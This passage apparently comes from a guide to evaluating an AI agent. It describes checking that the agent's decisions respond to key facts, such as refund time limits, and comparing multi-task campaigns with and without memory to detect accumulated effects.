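The developer should then change a fact that matters in each situation, such as whether a refund request is within the time limit, and check that the agent changes its decision. Without this check, an agent that ignored everything could pass the test.

In the last stage, the developer checks for effects that build up through memory by running eight campaigns with random cards and eight with control texts, as suggested earlier for Chan's experiment. Each campaign starts with an empty memory store. If the single decisions showed no effect but the two groups of campaigns differ, the developer can repeat the campaigns with memory wiped after every task. If the difference then disappears, the stored notes are probably the place to intervene.
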